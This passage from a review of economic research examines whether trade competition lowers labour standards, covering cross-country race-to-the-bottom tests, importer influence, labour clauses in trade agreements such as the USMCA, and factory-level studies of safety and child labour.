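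GDP weights are not equal, so the slope can take other values, but the problem remains. If a country has a share g of the whole group's GDP, and both gaps are measured from the group's GDP-weighted average, then

own gap = −((1 − g) ÷ g) × rivals' gap

For a country with 15 per cent of the group's GDP, the multiplier is −5.7. When Davies and Vadlamannati added year effects, their slope for the combined index changed from 0.41 to −5.8, and the slopes for practices and laws became −8.2 and −4.9. They dismiss these figures as a product of how the rivals' average is constructed, and the formula suggests they are right. The estimates probably reflect the few countries large enough to noticeably affect the group's average.

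### A race or a shared decline

Davies and Vadlamannati were therefore justified in leaving out year effects, but the same arithmetic casts doubt on their main estimate. If a country has 1 per cent of the group's GDP and scores 10 points below the group's average, its rivals' average is only 0.1 points above the group's. Almost every country in the study therefore has practically the same rivals' average in any given year, whichever countries it competes with. This is also true of the weights based on income and openness.

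The slope of 0.41 therefore mostly shows that countries' scores tend to fall in years when the average score falls. That would happen in a race to the bottom, but also if American diplomats began to report violations more thoroughly, or if a debt crisis led many governments to confront their unions at the same time.

The working paper controls for such shared changes only with a linear time trend. In that trend, scores fall by 0.29 points a year before the rivals' average is added to the equation and rise by 0.10 points a year afterwards. The rivals' average now accounts for the decline statistically, but the data can't show whether rivals' scores actually caused it.

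Davies and Vadlamannati's instruments do not help much either. They are rivals' scores from several years earlier and weighted averages of rivals' other characteristics, such as their level of democracy. These averages are also nearly the same for every country in a given year, so they cannot separate the influence of competitors from a worldwide change.

Plümper and Neumayer (2010), in *Model specification in the analysis of spatial dependence*, argue that estimates of how countries influence each other are biased unless researchers model common trends and shocks carefully. They repeated an earlier study of competition over taxes on capital and found that seemingly small changes to the equation greatly changed the result. *STADL UP!*, a paper on the same kind of data, adds that researchers who model change over time poorly tend to overstate the links between countries.

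Davies and Vadlamannati reasonably reply that if their slope merely reflected a shared trend, it should be similar in groups of countries whose scores declined at similar rates. Instead, the slope is 0.45 for countries with below-median rights and 0.06 for the rest, although the trends in the two groups are comparable. Countries with stronger rights also seem to respond to those with weaker rights, with a slope of 0.22, but not the other way round. This is what one would expect if competition pulled standards down.

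But a shared shock may affect some countries more than others. A change in reporting, for example, might shift scores much more in countries where violations are common. The comparison makes a simple trend a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out other shared causes.

Other comparisons give less support to the idea of a race. Among the poorer half of countries, the slope for the combined index is close to zero, though practices have a smaller positive slope. Among regions, only Latin America has a clearly positive slope for the combined index, and the Middle East and North Africa have one for practices. Sub-Saharan Africa and Europe have none. In Asia, where competition in export manufacturing is probably fiercest, the slopes are negative, which would mean that countries strengthened collective rights as their rivals weakened them. Without China and India, the negative slopes are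 no longer significant, but there is still no sign of a race.

A more convincing test must compare each country with its own set of rivals. If some clothing exporters weaken union rights, other clothing exporters should respond and oil exporters should not. A worldwide change in reporting would not produce that difference.

### Rivals that export similar goods

*Economic Competition, Policy Interdependence, and Labour Rights* (Wang 2018) examines competition for foreign investment, for export markets and against imports, using data from 1994 to 2009. It treats countries that export similar goods as closer rivals in export markets. Countries' labour practices depended on those of their economic competitors and deteriorated worldwide, which Wang interprets as a race to the bottom in practices. Labour laws were largely independent of competitors' laws and fluctuated more. The results were very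 similar with the Kucera-Mosley data.

Wang's result is useful support for Davies and Vadlamannati because it covers a partly different period and defines competitors differently. But Wang's statistical model did not include country effects, which would have removed lasting similarities between countries. Countries that export similar goods are often alike in other ways. Central American clothing exporters, for example, share a region, a legal tradition and much of their political history, so their labour practices may be similar even if none of them responds to the others.

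Wang's measure of similar exports is also rough, because it sorts all goods into only ten categories. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi point out that one category includes both wood products and steel, so a country that exports plywood could count as a close rival of one that exports girders.

### Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's test

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi argue that earlier researchers were too quick to interpret links between countries as a race to the bottom. Their test differs from earlier ones in five ways.

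In a race to the bottom, governments follow their rivals' cuts. An ordinary regression slope combines responses to cuts and to improvements, so it would be positive even if governments copied only improvements. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi therefore use only cases in which the rivals' weighted score fell from one year to the next.

The measure of similar exports uses a finer classification that separates wood products from steel. An even finer one would better reflect real competition between firms, but the trade data would be less reliable, especially for developing countries.

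**Volume.** If two rivals have the same mix of exports, a cut by the one with 10 per cent of the world market counts ten times as much as a cut by the one with 1 per cent. Davies and Vadlamannati's GDP weights don't account for what countries export, and Wang's weights for export competition leave out the volume of those exports.

Researchers usually scale the weights on each country's rivals to add up to one. This assumes that North Korea is as exposed to foreign competition as South Korea. It also means that a country with only one rival would respond just as strongly whether their exports were nearly identical or barely alike. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi instead scale all the weights by the same number, so that some countries face more pressure than others.

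To separate cause from effect, they use democracy and government ideology in rival countries as instruments for rivals' labour practices. The instruments predict those practices well, with F statistics of about 198 and 44 in the two datasets, and give results consistent with each other. If democracy itself spreads between competitors, countries would appear to follow each other, so this would not explain a failure to find a race.

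They applied this test only to practices, using the Kucera-Mosley data for 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and WorkR for 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. They included country effects, and used effects for five-year periods instead of single years because of the problem described above.

| Data | Slope (standard error) | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kucera-Mosley, 1985–2002 | 0.004 (0.025) | −0.045 to 0.053 |
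| WorkR, 1994–2010 | −0.025 (0.060) | −0.143 to 0.093 |

Neither slope is distinguishable from zero, and the WorkR estimate has the wrong sign for a race.

### How large an effect remains possible

The confidence intervals are narrow enough to be informative. At their upper ends, a one-point fall in the rivals' weighted score would lower a country's own score by 0.05 points in the Kucera-Mosley data and by 0.09 points in WorkR. The equivalent interval for Davies and Vadlamannati's practices estimate is 0.24 to 0.51.

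The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's weights do not add up to one for each country. But given how they scale the weights, the total should be about one at most, even for the most exposed country. If every rival's score fell by 1 point, the weighted score would then fall by no more than about 1 point, so the comparison should not understate how large the effect could still be.

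The long-run upper limit also depends on the carry-over from year to year. In the Kucera-Mosley data the carry-over is only 0.15, so the upper limit rises from 0.05 to 0.06 once a country has fully adjusted to a lasting cut by its rivals. In WorkR the carry-over is 0.73, and the upper limit rises from 0.09 to 0.34. The WorkR results are therefore consistent with countries matching as much as a third of their rivals' cuts in the long run, although the best estimate is still slightly below zero. Even a third is much less than the long-run figure of 0.91 implied by Davies and Vadlamannati's estimates for practices.

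The five-year effects could also partly hide a worldwide race. If competition led nearly all countries to weaken union rights in the late 1990s, the effect for that period would absorb much of the decline. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi get the same result when they replace these effects with a time trend, but a trend could also absorb a steady worldwide race. Their test is good at detecting whether countries under more pressure from close rivals cut more than others, but less good at detecting a race that affects all countries equally.

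They also varied the test, and found no race when they included years in which rivals improved, ignored export volumes, dropped the instruments, or looked only at low- and middle-income countries or only at non-democracies. When they scaled the weights in the usual way, the slope in the Kucera-Mosley data became significantly negative, which is the opposite of a race.

They found a hint of a race only when they used WorkR and sorted exports into the same ten broad categories as Wang. The slope was then positive and weakly significant, but not when they included the previous year's score. This suggests that Wang's result may depend partly on counting countries as rivals when they export different things.

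It is less clear why the result differs from Davies and Vadlamannati's, since reversing any one of the five choices does not bring back clear evidence of a race. The most likely reason is that Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi give each country its own set of rivals, whereas GDP weights give nearly every country the same ones. If so, countries' union rights did decline together, but not because exporters were following their closest competitors. Another possibility is that governments compete for foreign investment, which Davies and Vadlamannati studied, rather than for exports. However, GDP weights identify countries that attract a lot of investment, which may not be competing for the same factory.

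### The test for regulatory chill

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also ran their indirect test for regulatory chill, checking whether countries tend to improve their practices after close rivals do. They found no such tendency.

This is weaker evidence than their result on cuts. Cambodia's government, for example, might refuse to strengthen the right to strike because it fears losing orders to Vietnam. Even if Vietnam then strengthened its own right to strike, Cambodia might still refuse because Bangladesh, another rival, had not changed its rules. If exporters mainly fear one or two very large competitors whose standards stay low, improvements elsewhere will not reassure them. And where governments have already weakened the unions, nobody may be able to take advantage of a rival's improvement. Chill could therefore be common without showing up in the data.

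### What these tests leave out

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's result applies only to competition for export markets. They control for foreign investment but do not test whether governments respond to rivals for the same investment. They also do not test whether governments weaken labour rights to protect domestic firms from imports, which is the danger in Bagwell and Staiger's model. They measure rights by country, so they could miss a race between individual suppliers to the same brands.

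All three studies are mainly about collective rights, but governments may be more likely to compete over dismissal rules and working hours if investors care more about those than about unions. Janz and Messerschmidt, in a draft of their study of investment and labour law, quote Davies and Vadlamannati as acknowledging that labour policy includes an "unobserved measure (such as working conditions)" as well as bargaining rights. Olney found that OECD countries loosened dismissal rules together, but that estimate also became negative with year effects. Nobody seems to have run a test like Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's for cost-bearing standards in developing countries.

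These studies also use no data from after 2010, so they do not cover the worldwide decline in the ILO's indicator since 2015. Neither Wang nor Davies and Vadlamannati appear to have published a reply to the 2022 study.

Countries may also respond to their competitors by moving in the opposite direction. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi suggest that some governments try to move into higher-quality production when rivals cut standards, which could explain why the average response is close to zero. *The systemic effects of labour rights promotion* (Guasti 2020) found some evidence that when a country signed a US trade agreement with labour provisions, labour abuses could increase among its competitors. These competitors were responding to an improvement, so this is not a race to the bottom, but competition would still leave their workers worse off.

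## Studies of importing countries' standards and trade-agreement labour clauses

Exporting countries depend on importing countries, which can push labour standards up. Developing countries that export mainly to countries with strong union laws tend to adopt slightly stronger union laws. The evidence that their practices improve too is much weaker. Latin American governments also increased labour inspection around the time they signed trade agreements with the United States, although some did so before the agreements took effect, apparently to secure them.

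### How customers can raise standards

The California effect is named after the state's strict limits on car emissions. The political scientist David Vogel described in 1995 how manufacturers met these limits because California was too large a market to lose. It took half of Germany's car exports to the United States. Competition between firms then helped to raise standards, because German carmakers that had already paid for cleaner engines lobbied for similar rules in Europe so that their competitors would have to pay too.

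Labour standards are harder to transmit in this way because officials can't check them by testing the product, as they can with a car's exhaust. Inspecting a shirt doesn't reveal whether the person who sewed it was free to join a union. World trade rules also generally prevent governments from blocking imports over the producer's treatment of its workers, with an exception for prison labour. The pressure therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as campaigners who embarrass well-known brands. These brands often own few factories. In 2008 Nike had fewer than 25,000 employees, while its suppliers employed about 700,000 people in more than 700 factories.

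Greenhill and colleagues tested whether such pressure affects collective rights across whole countries. For each of 90 developing countries, they calculated the average score of its customers, weighted by how much each one buys:

customers' average for country *i* = sum, over every customer *j*, of (exports from *i* to *j* ÷ total exports of *i*) × score of *j*

Suppose a country sends 50 per cent of its exports to a customer that scores 26, 30 per cent to one that scores 22, and 20 per cent to one that scores 12. Weighted by export share, its customers' average score is 22. If the first customer's share falls to 30 per cent and the last one's rises to 40 per cent, the average drops to 19.2, even though no customer has changed its laws.

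They used the Kucera-Mosley data for 1986 to 2002, with scores arranged so that higher numbers mean better rights. Laws and practices are scored separately. The table shows the change in a country's score associated with a one-point rise in the average score of the countries it exports to.

| | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Practices | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.13 |

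The effect on laws is moderate. Among Greenhill and colleagues' seven example exporters for 2002, the customers' average ranges from 22.0 for Thailand to 27.4 for the Democratic Republic of Congo. A gap of that size would correspond to a difference of about 1.6 points in the exporters' own laws after three years, on a scale from 0 to 28.5. Other influences can easily outweigh this. Congo, which sold two-thirds of its exports to Belgium, had the weakest laws of the seven despite having the highest customer average.

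### Whether customers are the cause

Importers might prefer to buy from countries with good labour laws, in which case the laws would explain the trade. To check this, Greenhill and colleagues predicted each country's exports from characteristics such as distance, economic size, shared language and colonial history, and recalculated the customers' average from the predictions. The results hardly changed. The effect on laws also remained when they added year effects, which are informative here because every exporter has its own set of customers, and when they controlled for the labour rights of countries with the same language, religion or colonial past.

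The effect on practices did not hold up in either of the last two tests. Greenhill and colleagues suggest that a government under pressure from abroad finds it easier to pass a law than to change what happens in factories. Buyers and activists can also read a law from a distance.

Even the result for laws depends mainly on differences between countries. Greenhill and colleagues did not use country effects in their main analysis because the customers' average varies much more between countries than over time. When they add country effects, they report significant results only from a version that leaves out income and population. So it is unclear whether a country improves its laws after it finds customers with higher standards. Countries with the same customers are also often rivals, as Honduras and El Salvador are in the American clothing market, so they may be copying each other.

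The slope is also positive whether exporters raise their standards towards those of customers with higher ones or lower them towards those of customers with lower ones. Greenhill and colleagues think exporters mostly raise their standards, because governments rarely repeal labour laws to please a customer who does not care about them. That seems reasonable for laws, but a sizeable minority of the countries in the data sold to customers whose standards were, on average, lower than their own.

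### Exports to China

In the early 2000s, many African exporters began selling much more to China, where independent unions are illegal and campaigners have little room to pressure importers. Adolph, Quince and Prakash (2017) asked in *The Shanghai Effect* whether this shift lowered labour standards in Africa. They argue that it depends largely on which customers China replaced.

They illustrate this with an invented African country that exports ten units. Two go to a country with a labour practices score of 10, two to China, which scores 15, two to a country that scores 24, and four to one that scores 27.5. The exporter then sells one more unit to China. The last column of the table applies their main estimate for African countries. This is a slope of 0.15 in the first year, which grows to about 0.33 as the effect accumulates.

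| Where the extra unit comes from | Customers' average (20.8 before) | Eventual change in the country's own score |
|---|---|---|
| New production | 20.3 | −0.2 |
| All other customers, in proportion | 20.1 | −0.2 |
| The customer with the lowest standards | 21.3 | +0.2 |
| The customer with the highest standards | 19.6 | −0.4 |

More trade with China can therefore slightly raise an exporter's labour standards if it replaces trade with a country with lower standards than China's. It does most harm when it replaces trade with Europe or the United States, because China demands much less of exporters on labour standards.

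Adolph and colleagues used data on 49 African countries between 1986 and 2002 to estimate the relationship between importing countries' labour standards and exporters' labour practices. They then simulated labour practices in 43 of those countries as if exports to China had already reached their 2009 level in the late 1990s. For Africa as a whole, the effect was small. If China had displaced the customers with the highest standards, practices would have worsened by at least half a point on a 27.5-point scale in nine countries. Mauritania and Zambia, which sent nearly half their exports to China, were among the worst affected. Even in the worst-affected countries, the simulated decline was rarely as large as a quarter of a standard deviation.

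These figures are closer to a projection than a measurement. Adolph and colleagues did not establish which customers China had replaced. They also tried to estimate a separate effect for China, but the result was too imprecise to use, so they assumed in the simulation that China influences its suppliers in the same way as any other customer. A repeat with the three-level CIRI index, which runs to 2010, identified mostly the same countries, but the slope was only weakly significant.

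Unlike Greenhill and colleagues, they found that the link between customers' labour practices and exporters' practices remained when they included country effects. However, their equation has no year effects, and labour practices were deteriorating in both China and Africa during these years. When Greenhill and colleagues added year effects, the link disappeared, and the same might happen here.

The exports also fit the theory poorly. Mauritania sells iron ore, Zambia copper and Mali gold. European shoppers can boycott a clothing brand, but few know who mined the copper in their wiring, so European customers probably did little for Zambian miners before China arrived.

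The Shanghai effect, if real, differs from a race to the bottom, because an African government that relaxes its standards in this way is responding to customers who no longer ask about them, not to a rival's cut. But the effect suggests that a European tariff on goods from countries with poor labour rights could backfire by diverting those goods to buyers with weaker labour requirements.

### Labour clauses in trade agreements

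A government can also make better labour standards a condition of access to its market. In 1984 the United States began requiring them of developing countries that wanted tariff reductions under its Generalized System of Preferences. By 2000 it had conducted about 100 labour reviews of 42 countries and suspended the preferences of 13. After developing countries kept labour standards off the WTO's agenda in 1996, supporters of a social clause focused on smaller trade agreements.

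Labour clauses in American trade agreements have become stricter over time. NAFTA's side agreement allowed sanctions only for a persistent failure to enforce rules on safety, child labour or minimum wages. Disputes about the right to organise could go no further than talks between ministers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Labor Enforcement Issues in U.S. FTAs* (2020) explains. The agreement with Chile, signed in 2003, covered union rights as well but limited fines to $15 million a year. The agreement with Peru, signed in 2006, required each country to adopt and maintain basic labour rights in its laws and practices, whereas the Chilean agreement had only required each country to "strive to ensure" them. It also removed the special limit on penalties.

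The best evidence that trade agreements change the enforcement of labour law is Dewan and Ronconi's *U.S. Free Trade Agreements and Enforcement of Labor Law in Latin America* (2018). As their 2014 working paper explains, they compared ten countries that signed agreements with the United States after 2000 with 15 Latin American and Caribbean countries that did not, using data from 2000 to 2012. They included country and year effects and controlled for income, unemployment, democracy and the president's ideology, among other things.

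Signing an agreement was associated with 11 to 12 more inspectors per million workers, an increase of about 20 per cent, and with roughly 2.5 more inspections per thousand workers, an increase of about 60 per cent. Inspections rose faster than staff, so each inspector carried out more of them. This is consistent with reports of new vehicles, computers and training in the region, some of which the United States paid for. One American programme in Central America and the Dominican Republic spent $13.4 million between 2003 and 2008. Part of the improvement may therefore be due to aid, and a labour clause without funding would not produce that part.

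The averages also hide large differences between countries. The number of inspectors per million workers rose by more than 50 in El Salvador and Panama but fell by about 16 in Guatemala. It also fell in Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Honduras and Nicaragua, so half of the signatories had fewer inspectors per worker after signing than before. Dewan and Ronconi could find the number of inspections for only 188 of 325 country-years.

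Comparing signatories with other countries may also exaggerate the benefit. Guasti's evidence suggests that labour abuses could increase among the competitors of countries that signed these agreements. If some non-signatories cut back on inspection for that reason, the gap between the two groups would widen without any extra gain for workers in the signatories.

### Evidence of little or no effect

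Greenhill and colleagues found less encouraging results when they included trade agreements in their analysis. Developing countries in agreements with enforceable human rights conditions had somewhat better labour laws, by about 0.9 points, but no better practices. Those in agreements with unenforceable conditions had practices that were 0.7 points worse a year later. Greenhill and colleagues suspect that governments with poor records prefer to sign promises that nobody can enforce. Adolph and colleagues found a similar pattern in Africa.

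These results do not necessarily contradict Dewan and Ronconi's. Greenhill and colleagues studied human rights conditions in general, in agreements with the United States, Europe and others, and their data end before most of the stricter American agreements. The studies also measure different outcomes, and a country can hire inspectors who check wages and safety while employers continue to dismiss union organisers.

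Mexico's experience under NAFTA also suggests that a weak clause achieves little. Dewan and Ronconi found that federal inspections per worker fell slightly after 1994, about as much as in Brazil, which had signed no such agreement. Fines increased, but from only two per million workers. These figures exclude inspections by Mexico's state governments, so they are only a rough guide.

Even a stronger clause is of limited use if complaints rarely succeed. The first labour dispute to reach a panel under an American trade agreement concerned Guatemala. In 2017 the panel accepted that Guatemala had failed to enforce its law for some workers, but the United States lost because it had not shown a sustained pattern of failures that affected trade. Under such a rule, a complaint about trade unionists dismissed from a bus company or a hospital would be unlikely to succeed, because the effect on trade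 would be hard to show.

### Improving to win an agreement

Dewan and Ronconi's figures show when enforcement improved. The table compares countries that signed an agreement with those that did not, with the ratio between the two groups set to 1 in the year of signature.

| | Three years before | One year before | Year of signature | One year after | Three years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors per worker | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.07 |
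| Inspections per worker | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.33 |

About three-quarters of the relative increase in inspectors had happened by the year of signature, while about three-quarters of the increase in inspections came later. Governments seem to have hired inspectors during the negotiations and expanded inspections after signing.

This makes the estimate of 20 per cent more inspectors harder to interpret. Comparing the years before and after signature understates the agreement's effect if governments hired inspectors early because they wanted an agreement, and overstates it if they were already expanding their inspectorates for other reasons.

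Colombia's case supports the first explanation. It signed its trade agreement in 2006, but the Obama administration would not send it to Congress until Colombia had taken steps to protect workers and unions. The two governments agreed a plan of more than 25 measures, with deadlines between April and December 2011, and Colombia hired many more inspectors that year. In Dewan and Ronconi's data, this increase counts as an improvement after signature, although the agreement did not take effect until 2012. Panama, where the number of inspectors rose so sharply, also signed years before its agreement took effect, which happened only in the last months covered by the data.

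Much of the apparent effect of labour clauses may therefore come from countries wanting American approval. This may not matter much to workers at first, since inspectors hired to win over Congress can still inspect factories. It matters more later, because the United States loses its strongest bargaining tool once it approves the agreement. The increase in inspections lasted at least three years after signature, but some countries were still waiting for approval during those years. A better test would follow the same countries for a decade after their agreements took effect.

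### Cambodia's garment quotas

The United States avoided this problem in Cambodia by offering a reward that the country had to keep earning. Under a textile agreement that ran from 1999 to 2004, Cambodia could export more clothing to the United States if it enforced its own labour law. ILO monitors inspected the factories, so the decision on extra quota did not depend on the government's claims. Clothing and textiles brought in 80 per cent of Cambodia's export earnings, which made the extra quota very valuable.

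According to the studies that Greenhill and colleagues cite, factories widely respected collective rights and rules on working conditions, though they did not always comply with the law. Several American buyers increased their orders, and Cambodia began promoting itself as a country without sweatshops. These are case studies without a comparison group, and the industry was growing quickly, so wages and conditions might have improved somewhat anyway.

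The programme also operated under unusual conditions, because until the end of 2004 rich countries limited clothing imports from most large exporters, including China. A buyer who disliked the cost of Cambodian labour law could not count on moving all its orders to a cheaper country, which might have no quota left. The quotas therefore held back competition that might have undermined the standards the scheme rewarded. When the worldwide quotas ended, the United States had no extra quota to offer, and Cambodia faced its rivals directly. ILO monitoring continued, but exporters had a weaker incentive to comply. Cambodia's experience is good evidence that exporters will respond to a large and regular reward, but weaker evidence that standards can withstand open competition.

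### Complaints about single factories

The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in 2020, lets governments act against individual workplaces. If workers at a Mexican export factory cannot organise freely, anyone, including a union, can complain to the American government, which can ask Mexico to investigate. If the two governments do not settle the matter and a panel confirms the violation, the United States can withdraw tariff benefits from that factory's goods. For repeated violations, it can refuse the goods entry.

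The rapid-response mechanism in the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement can penalise the individual employer responsible for a violation. A penalty on a whole country also hurts firms that treat their workers well, which is one reason governments seldom impose one. In the mechanism's first case, in 2021, the United States questioned a union vote at a General Motors plant in Silao, Mexico. The workers then rejected a contract signed by a long-established union, elected an independent union and won a pay rise of 8.5 per cent.

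Mexican and Canadian unions credit the mechanism with "dozens of victories" of this kind. But in their joint statement, *Canadian and Mexican unions call for improved labour rights protections* (Trade Justice Network, 2026), they also complain of flawed investigations and long delays by panels. They say that unions that serve employers remain common in Mexico, and that multinationals still set workers in the three countries against each other in a race to the bottom. The unions want the mechanism to cover more sectors and other basic rights, such as safety and freedom from discrimination, and to apply fully to the United States and Canada.

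The unions' mixed verdict is credible, even though they have an interest in a stronger mechanism. Dozens of successes are few for a country with thousands of export factories, although other employers may have changed their behaviour to avoid a complaint. Nobody can count those employers from a list of cases, because complaints come mostly from places where workers are already organised. The mechanism also helped to enforce a reform that Mexico had already adopted in 2019, partly to get the US Congress to approve the agreement and so secure access to the US market.

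That access is now less certain. On 1 July 2026, the United States declined to extend the USMCA in its current form. Insurance Journal's *US Declines to Extend North American Trade Deal* (2026) cites manufacturing jobs and trade deficits as the reasons. The agreement stays in force until July 2036, with annual reviews, and its dispute procedures still apply, according to the law firm White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review*. USTR's *Joint Statement from Ambassador Jamieson Greer and Mexican Secretary of Economy* (2026) lists labour among the subjects of a negotiating round in July. Xinhua's *Mexico working on trade talks ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) reports that Mexico's president said in late October that the two countries had made progress but had not agreed on Mexico's priorities, which include lower American tariffs on steel, aluminium and cars.

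Annual reviews could work a little like Cambodia's quotas, because Mexico must now keep earning its access. But this would help workers only if the United States used the reviews to ask for better labour rights. If it mainly wants factories to move back, Mexico may have to make its concessions on other issues. And if Mexican exporters face high tariffs whatever they do, the threat of losing tariff benefits will matter less to them.

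### Europe's retreat on supply chains

In 2024, the European Union adopted the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which requires large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their own operations and supply chains, and to act on what they find. The directive places a legal duty on buyers, whereas the California effect relies on their fear of bad publicity.

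The EU narrowed the law before any company had to comply with it. The European Commission proposed changes in February 2025 to reduce the burden on firms and make Europe more competitive, and the EU adopted the final version a year later.

| | 2024 law | Final text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
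| Companies start to comply | In stages from 2027 | July 2029 |
| Right to sue | Common EU rules on liability | Left to national law |
| Fines | Maximum of at least 5 per cent of worldwide turnover | Maximum of 3 per cent |

The law keeps its core requirement that the largest companies check their suppliers. It no longer covers many medium-sized importers, and workers abroad may find it harder to win compensation in some European courts.

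Supporters of the change argued that European firms would bear costs that their American and Chinese competitors avoid, which is the argument Necker described for Sunday work. The episode may not amount to a race to the bottom among importers, but it shows that such arguments can influence the governments of rich countries with strong labour laws.

But it fits the definition of a race only loosely. Europe's main competitors had never had a similar law to weaken. The directive also applies to foreign companies with large sales in the EU, so European firms would have been at a disadvantage mainly in other markets. And some of the pressure came from governments with bargaining power, whose threats can change a law even when no firm is losing sales to a rival. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU promised the United States to try to ensure that the directive would not unduly restrict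 transatlantic trade. Qatar warned that it might stop selling gas to Europe.

Regulatory chill describes the outcome better, because fear of competition, together with pressure from abroad, stopped the EU from raising a standard as far as it had planned. As a result, factories in Bangladesh will not receive a protection they had been due to get. Nobody knows how much they lost, because the original law was never applied. Cross-country studies of the California effect would not detect the change, because they rate importing countries by how those countries treat their own workers, and Europe's rating on that measure is the same as before.

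## Studies of factories and households exposed to trade

National indices can miss changes in individual factories and homes. A country's score may stay the same while its exporters install fire exits and its other manufacturers, losing customers to imports, neglect safety. Studies of factories and households measure conditions more directly. Most compare workers or families exposed to a change in trade with similar ones who were not.

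Workers generally did better where local firms gained an export market and worse where firms faced new competition from imports. Pressure from foreign buyers and campaigners raised pay or safety in export factories, sometimes leaving other workers worse off. There is good evidence from American plants facing Chinese imports that competition can make individual firms less safe, but the evidence on garment exporters in poor countries is more mixed.

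### New export markets

When Vietnam opened its rice market in the 1990s, the price of rice rose more in some regions than in others. Higher prices could have increased child labour by making children's work in the fields more valuable, or reduced it by making farming families richer and less reliant on that work. Using household surveys, Edmonds and Pavcnik (2005) found in *The effect of trade liberalization on child labor* that child labour fell where the price rose.

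The benefit depended on whether families sold rice or only bought it. Harrison and Scorse (2004), in *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, describe an earlier version of this research, which found that child labour fell in the countryside but rose in the towns, where higher rice prices made families poorer. Most Vietnamese lived in the countryside, so child labour fell overall. This fits the cross-country studies, in which income explains most of the link between trade and child labour.

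Myanmar opened rapidly to foreign trade after 2011. Tanaka (2020), in *Exporting Sweatshops?*, surveyed firms there and compared those whose access to foreign buyers differed for reasons unrelated to how they treated workers, such as what they made and how close they were to an airport. Exporting improved fire safety, health management and workers' freedom to negotiate. Wages rose and working hours fell, but neither change was statistically significant.

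One possible reason is that foreign buyers check labour standards. In Tanaka's research note *Impacts of Exporting on Working Conditions in Myanmar*, exporters were 12 percentage points more likely to have had a labour audit. The note's other explanation is that exporters grow, and a large factory can spread the cost of safety equipment over more workers. If size explains the improvement, exports to any customer should help, but if audits explain it, the improvement depends on having customers who care about labour standards.

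The benefits may extend beyond the factory. *Globalization and Female Empowerment* (Molina and Tanaka, 2020) compared women living near exporting and non-exporting garment factories in Myanmar. Those near exporters were more likely to have a job and less likely to suffer domestic violence.

Exports seem to make work safer in rich countries too. Li and Liang (2022), in *Can Exports Be Pain Relievers?*, used other countries' tariff cuts to isolate increases in foreign demand for American goods. An extra $1,000 of exports per worker lowered a plant's injury rate by 0.7 per cent, which implies about 55,000 fewer injuries a year in American manufacturing. Plants that already had low injury rates improved most, so the gap between safe and dangerous workplaces widened.

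### New import competition

India cut its tariffs sharply from 1991. Over the next decade, school attendance rose and child labour fell across the countryside. Edmonds, Pavcnik and Topalova (2010) found in *Trade Adjustment and Human Capital Investments* that both trends were weaker in districts where many people worked in industries that had lost tariff protection. Poverty rose in these districts relative to others, and families saved money by keeping children, especially girls, out of school. In a separate study of Indian cities, the same economists found that children exposed to the tariff cuts attended school less and worked more.

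These children suffered because their families had less money, although no employer or government had lowered labour standards. Edmonds and colleagues estimate that falling poverty explains about half of the rise in schooling and a third of the fall in child labour in India during the 1990s.

Competition affected employers' behaviour more directly in the United States. McManus and Schaur (2016), in *The effects of import competition on worker health*, studied injuries at manufacturing plants between 1996 and 2007, when Chinese imports were growing quickly. They reason that an injury costs a firm money for years, for example through higher insurance premiums, but a firm that closes escapes the later costs. If an injury costs $10,000 a year for five years, a firm certain to survive expects to pay $50,000. A firm with a 20 per cent chance of closing each year expects to pay only about $27,000,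 so it has less reason to spend managers' time on safety and more reason to push for output.

In a draft of the same paper, McManus and Schaur (2014) measure Chinese competition in two ways. The first is the growth of Chinese imports in each plant's industry, with Chinese exports to eight other rich countries as an instrument, so that changes in American demand would not distort the result. The second uses a 2001 decision to make low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent. Until then, Congress had voted on them every year, and Chinese exporters risked a much larger tariff increase in some industries than in others. Once that risk was gone, imports grew most in the industries that had faced the largest potential increases.

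By both measures, import competition made injury rates grow faster at the smallest plants. In the draft, average import growth over five years (128 per cent) added about 13 percentage points to the growth of injury rates at plants in the smallest tenth of the sample and about 10 points at the median plant. The tariff decision alone added about 6 points at the smallest plants. The largest plants showed no significant increase. The records mostly leave out plants with fewer than 40 workers, so the study provides little evidence about small workshops.

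At the smallest plants in the sample, these estimates amount to about one extra injury or illness a year for every 100 workers. Other research values an injury at 75 to 200 per cent of a year's income, so the added risk is equivalent to a pay cut of about 1 to 2 per cent. American injury rates were falling throughout this period for other reasons, so at many plants competition probably slowed the improvement in safety without reversing it, much as it did for schooling in rural India.

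Lai, Lu and Ng (2022), in *Import Competition and Workplace Safety in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector*, seem to contradict this. They found lower injury rates in industries that faced more import competition. But these industries also had a larger share of safe jobs, which may reconcile the two results.

An industry's injury rate can fall even when its remaining jobs become more dangerous, if imports eliminate enough of the riskiest jobs. Suppose an industry has 500 workers in dangerous jobs, with 10 injuries a year per 100 workers, and 500 in safer jobs, with 2 per 100. The overall rate is 6 per 100. If imports eliminate 300 of the dangerous jobs and every remaining job becomes 10 per cent riskier, the overall rate falls to 4.7. McManus and Schaur avoid much of this problem by following individual plants over time, so their study is the better guide to how competition affects the workers who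 remain.

| Change in trade | Where | Effect on exposed workers or families |
|---|---|---|
| Higher price for an export crop | Rural Vietnam | Less child labour |
| Access to foreign buyers | Garment factories in Myanmar | Better fire safety, health management and freedom to negotiate |
| Growing exports | US manufacturing | Fewer injuries |
| Lower import tariffs | Rural India | Smaller fall in child labour |
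| More Chinese imports | US manufacturing | More injuries, mainly at smaller plants |

This contrast may help explain why cross-country studies of trade disagree. They usually add exports and imports together, so opposite effects could cancel out.

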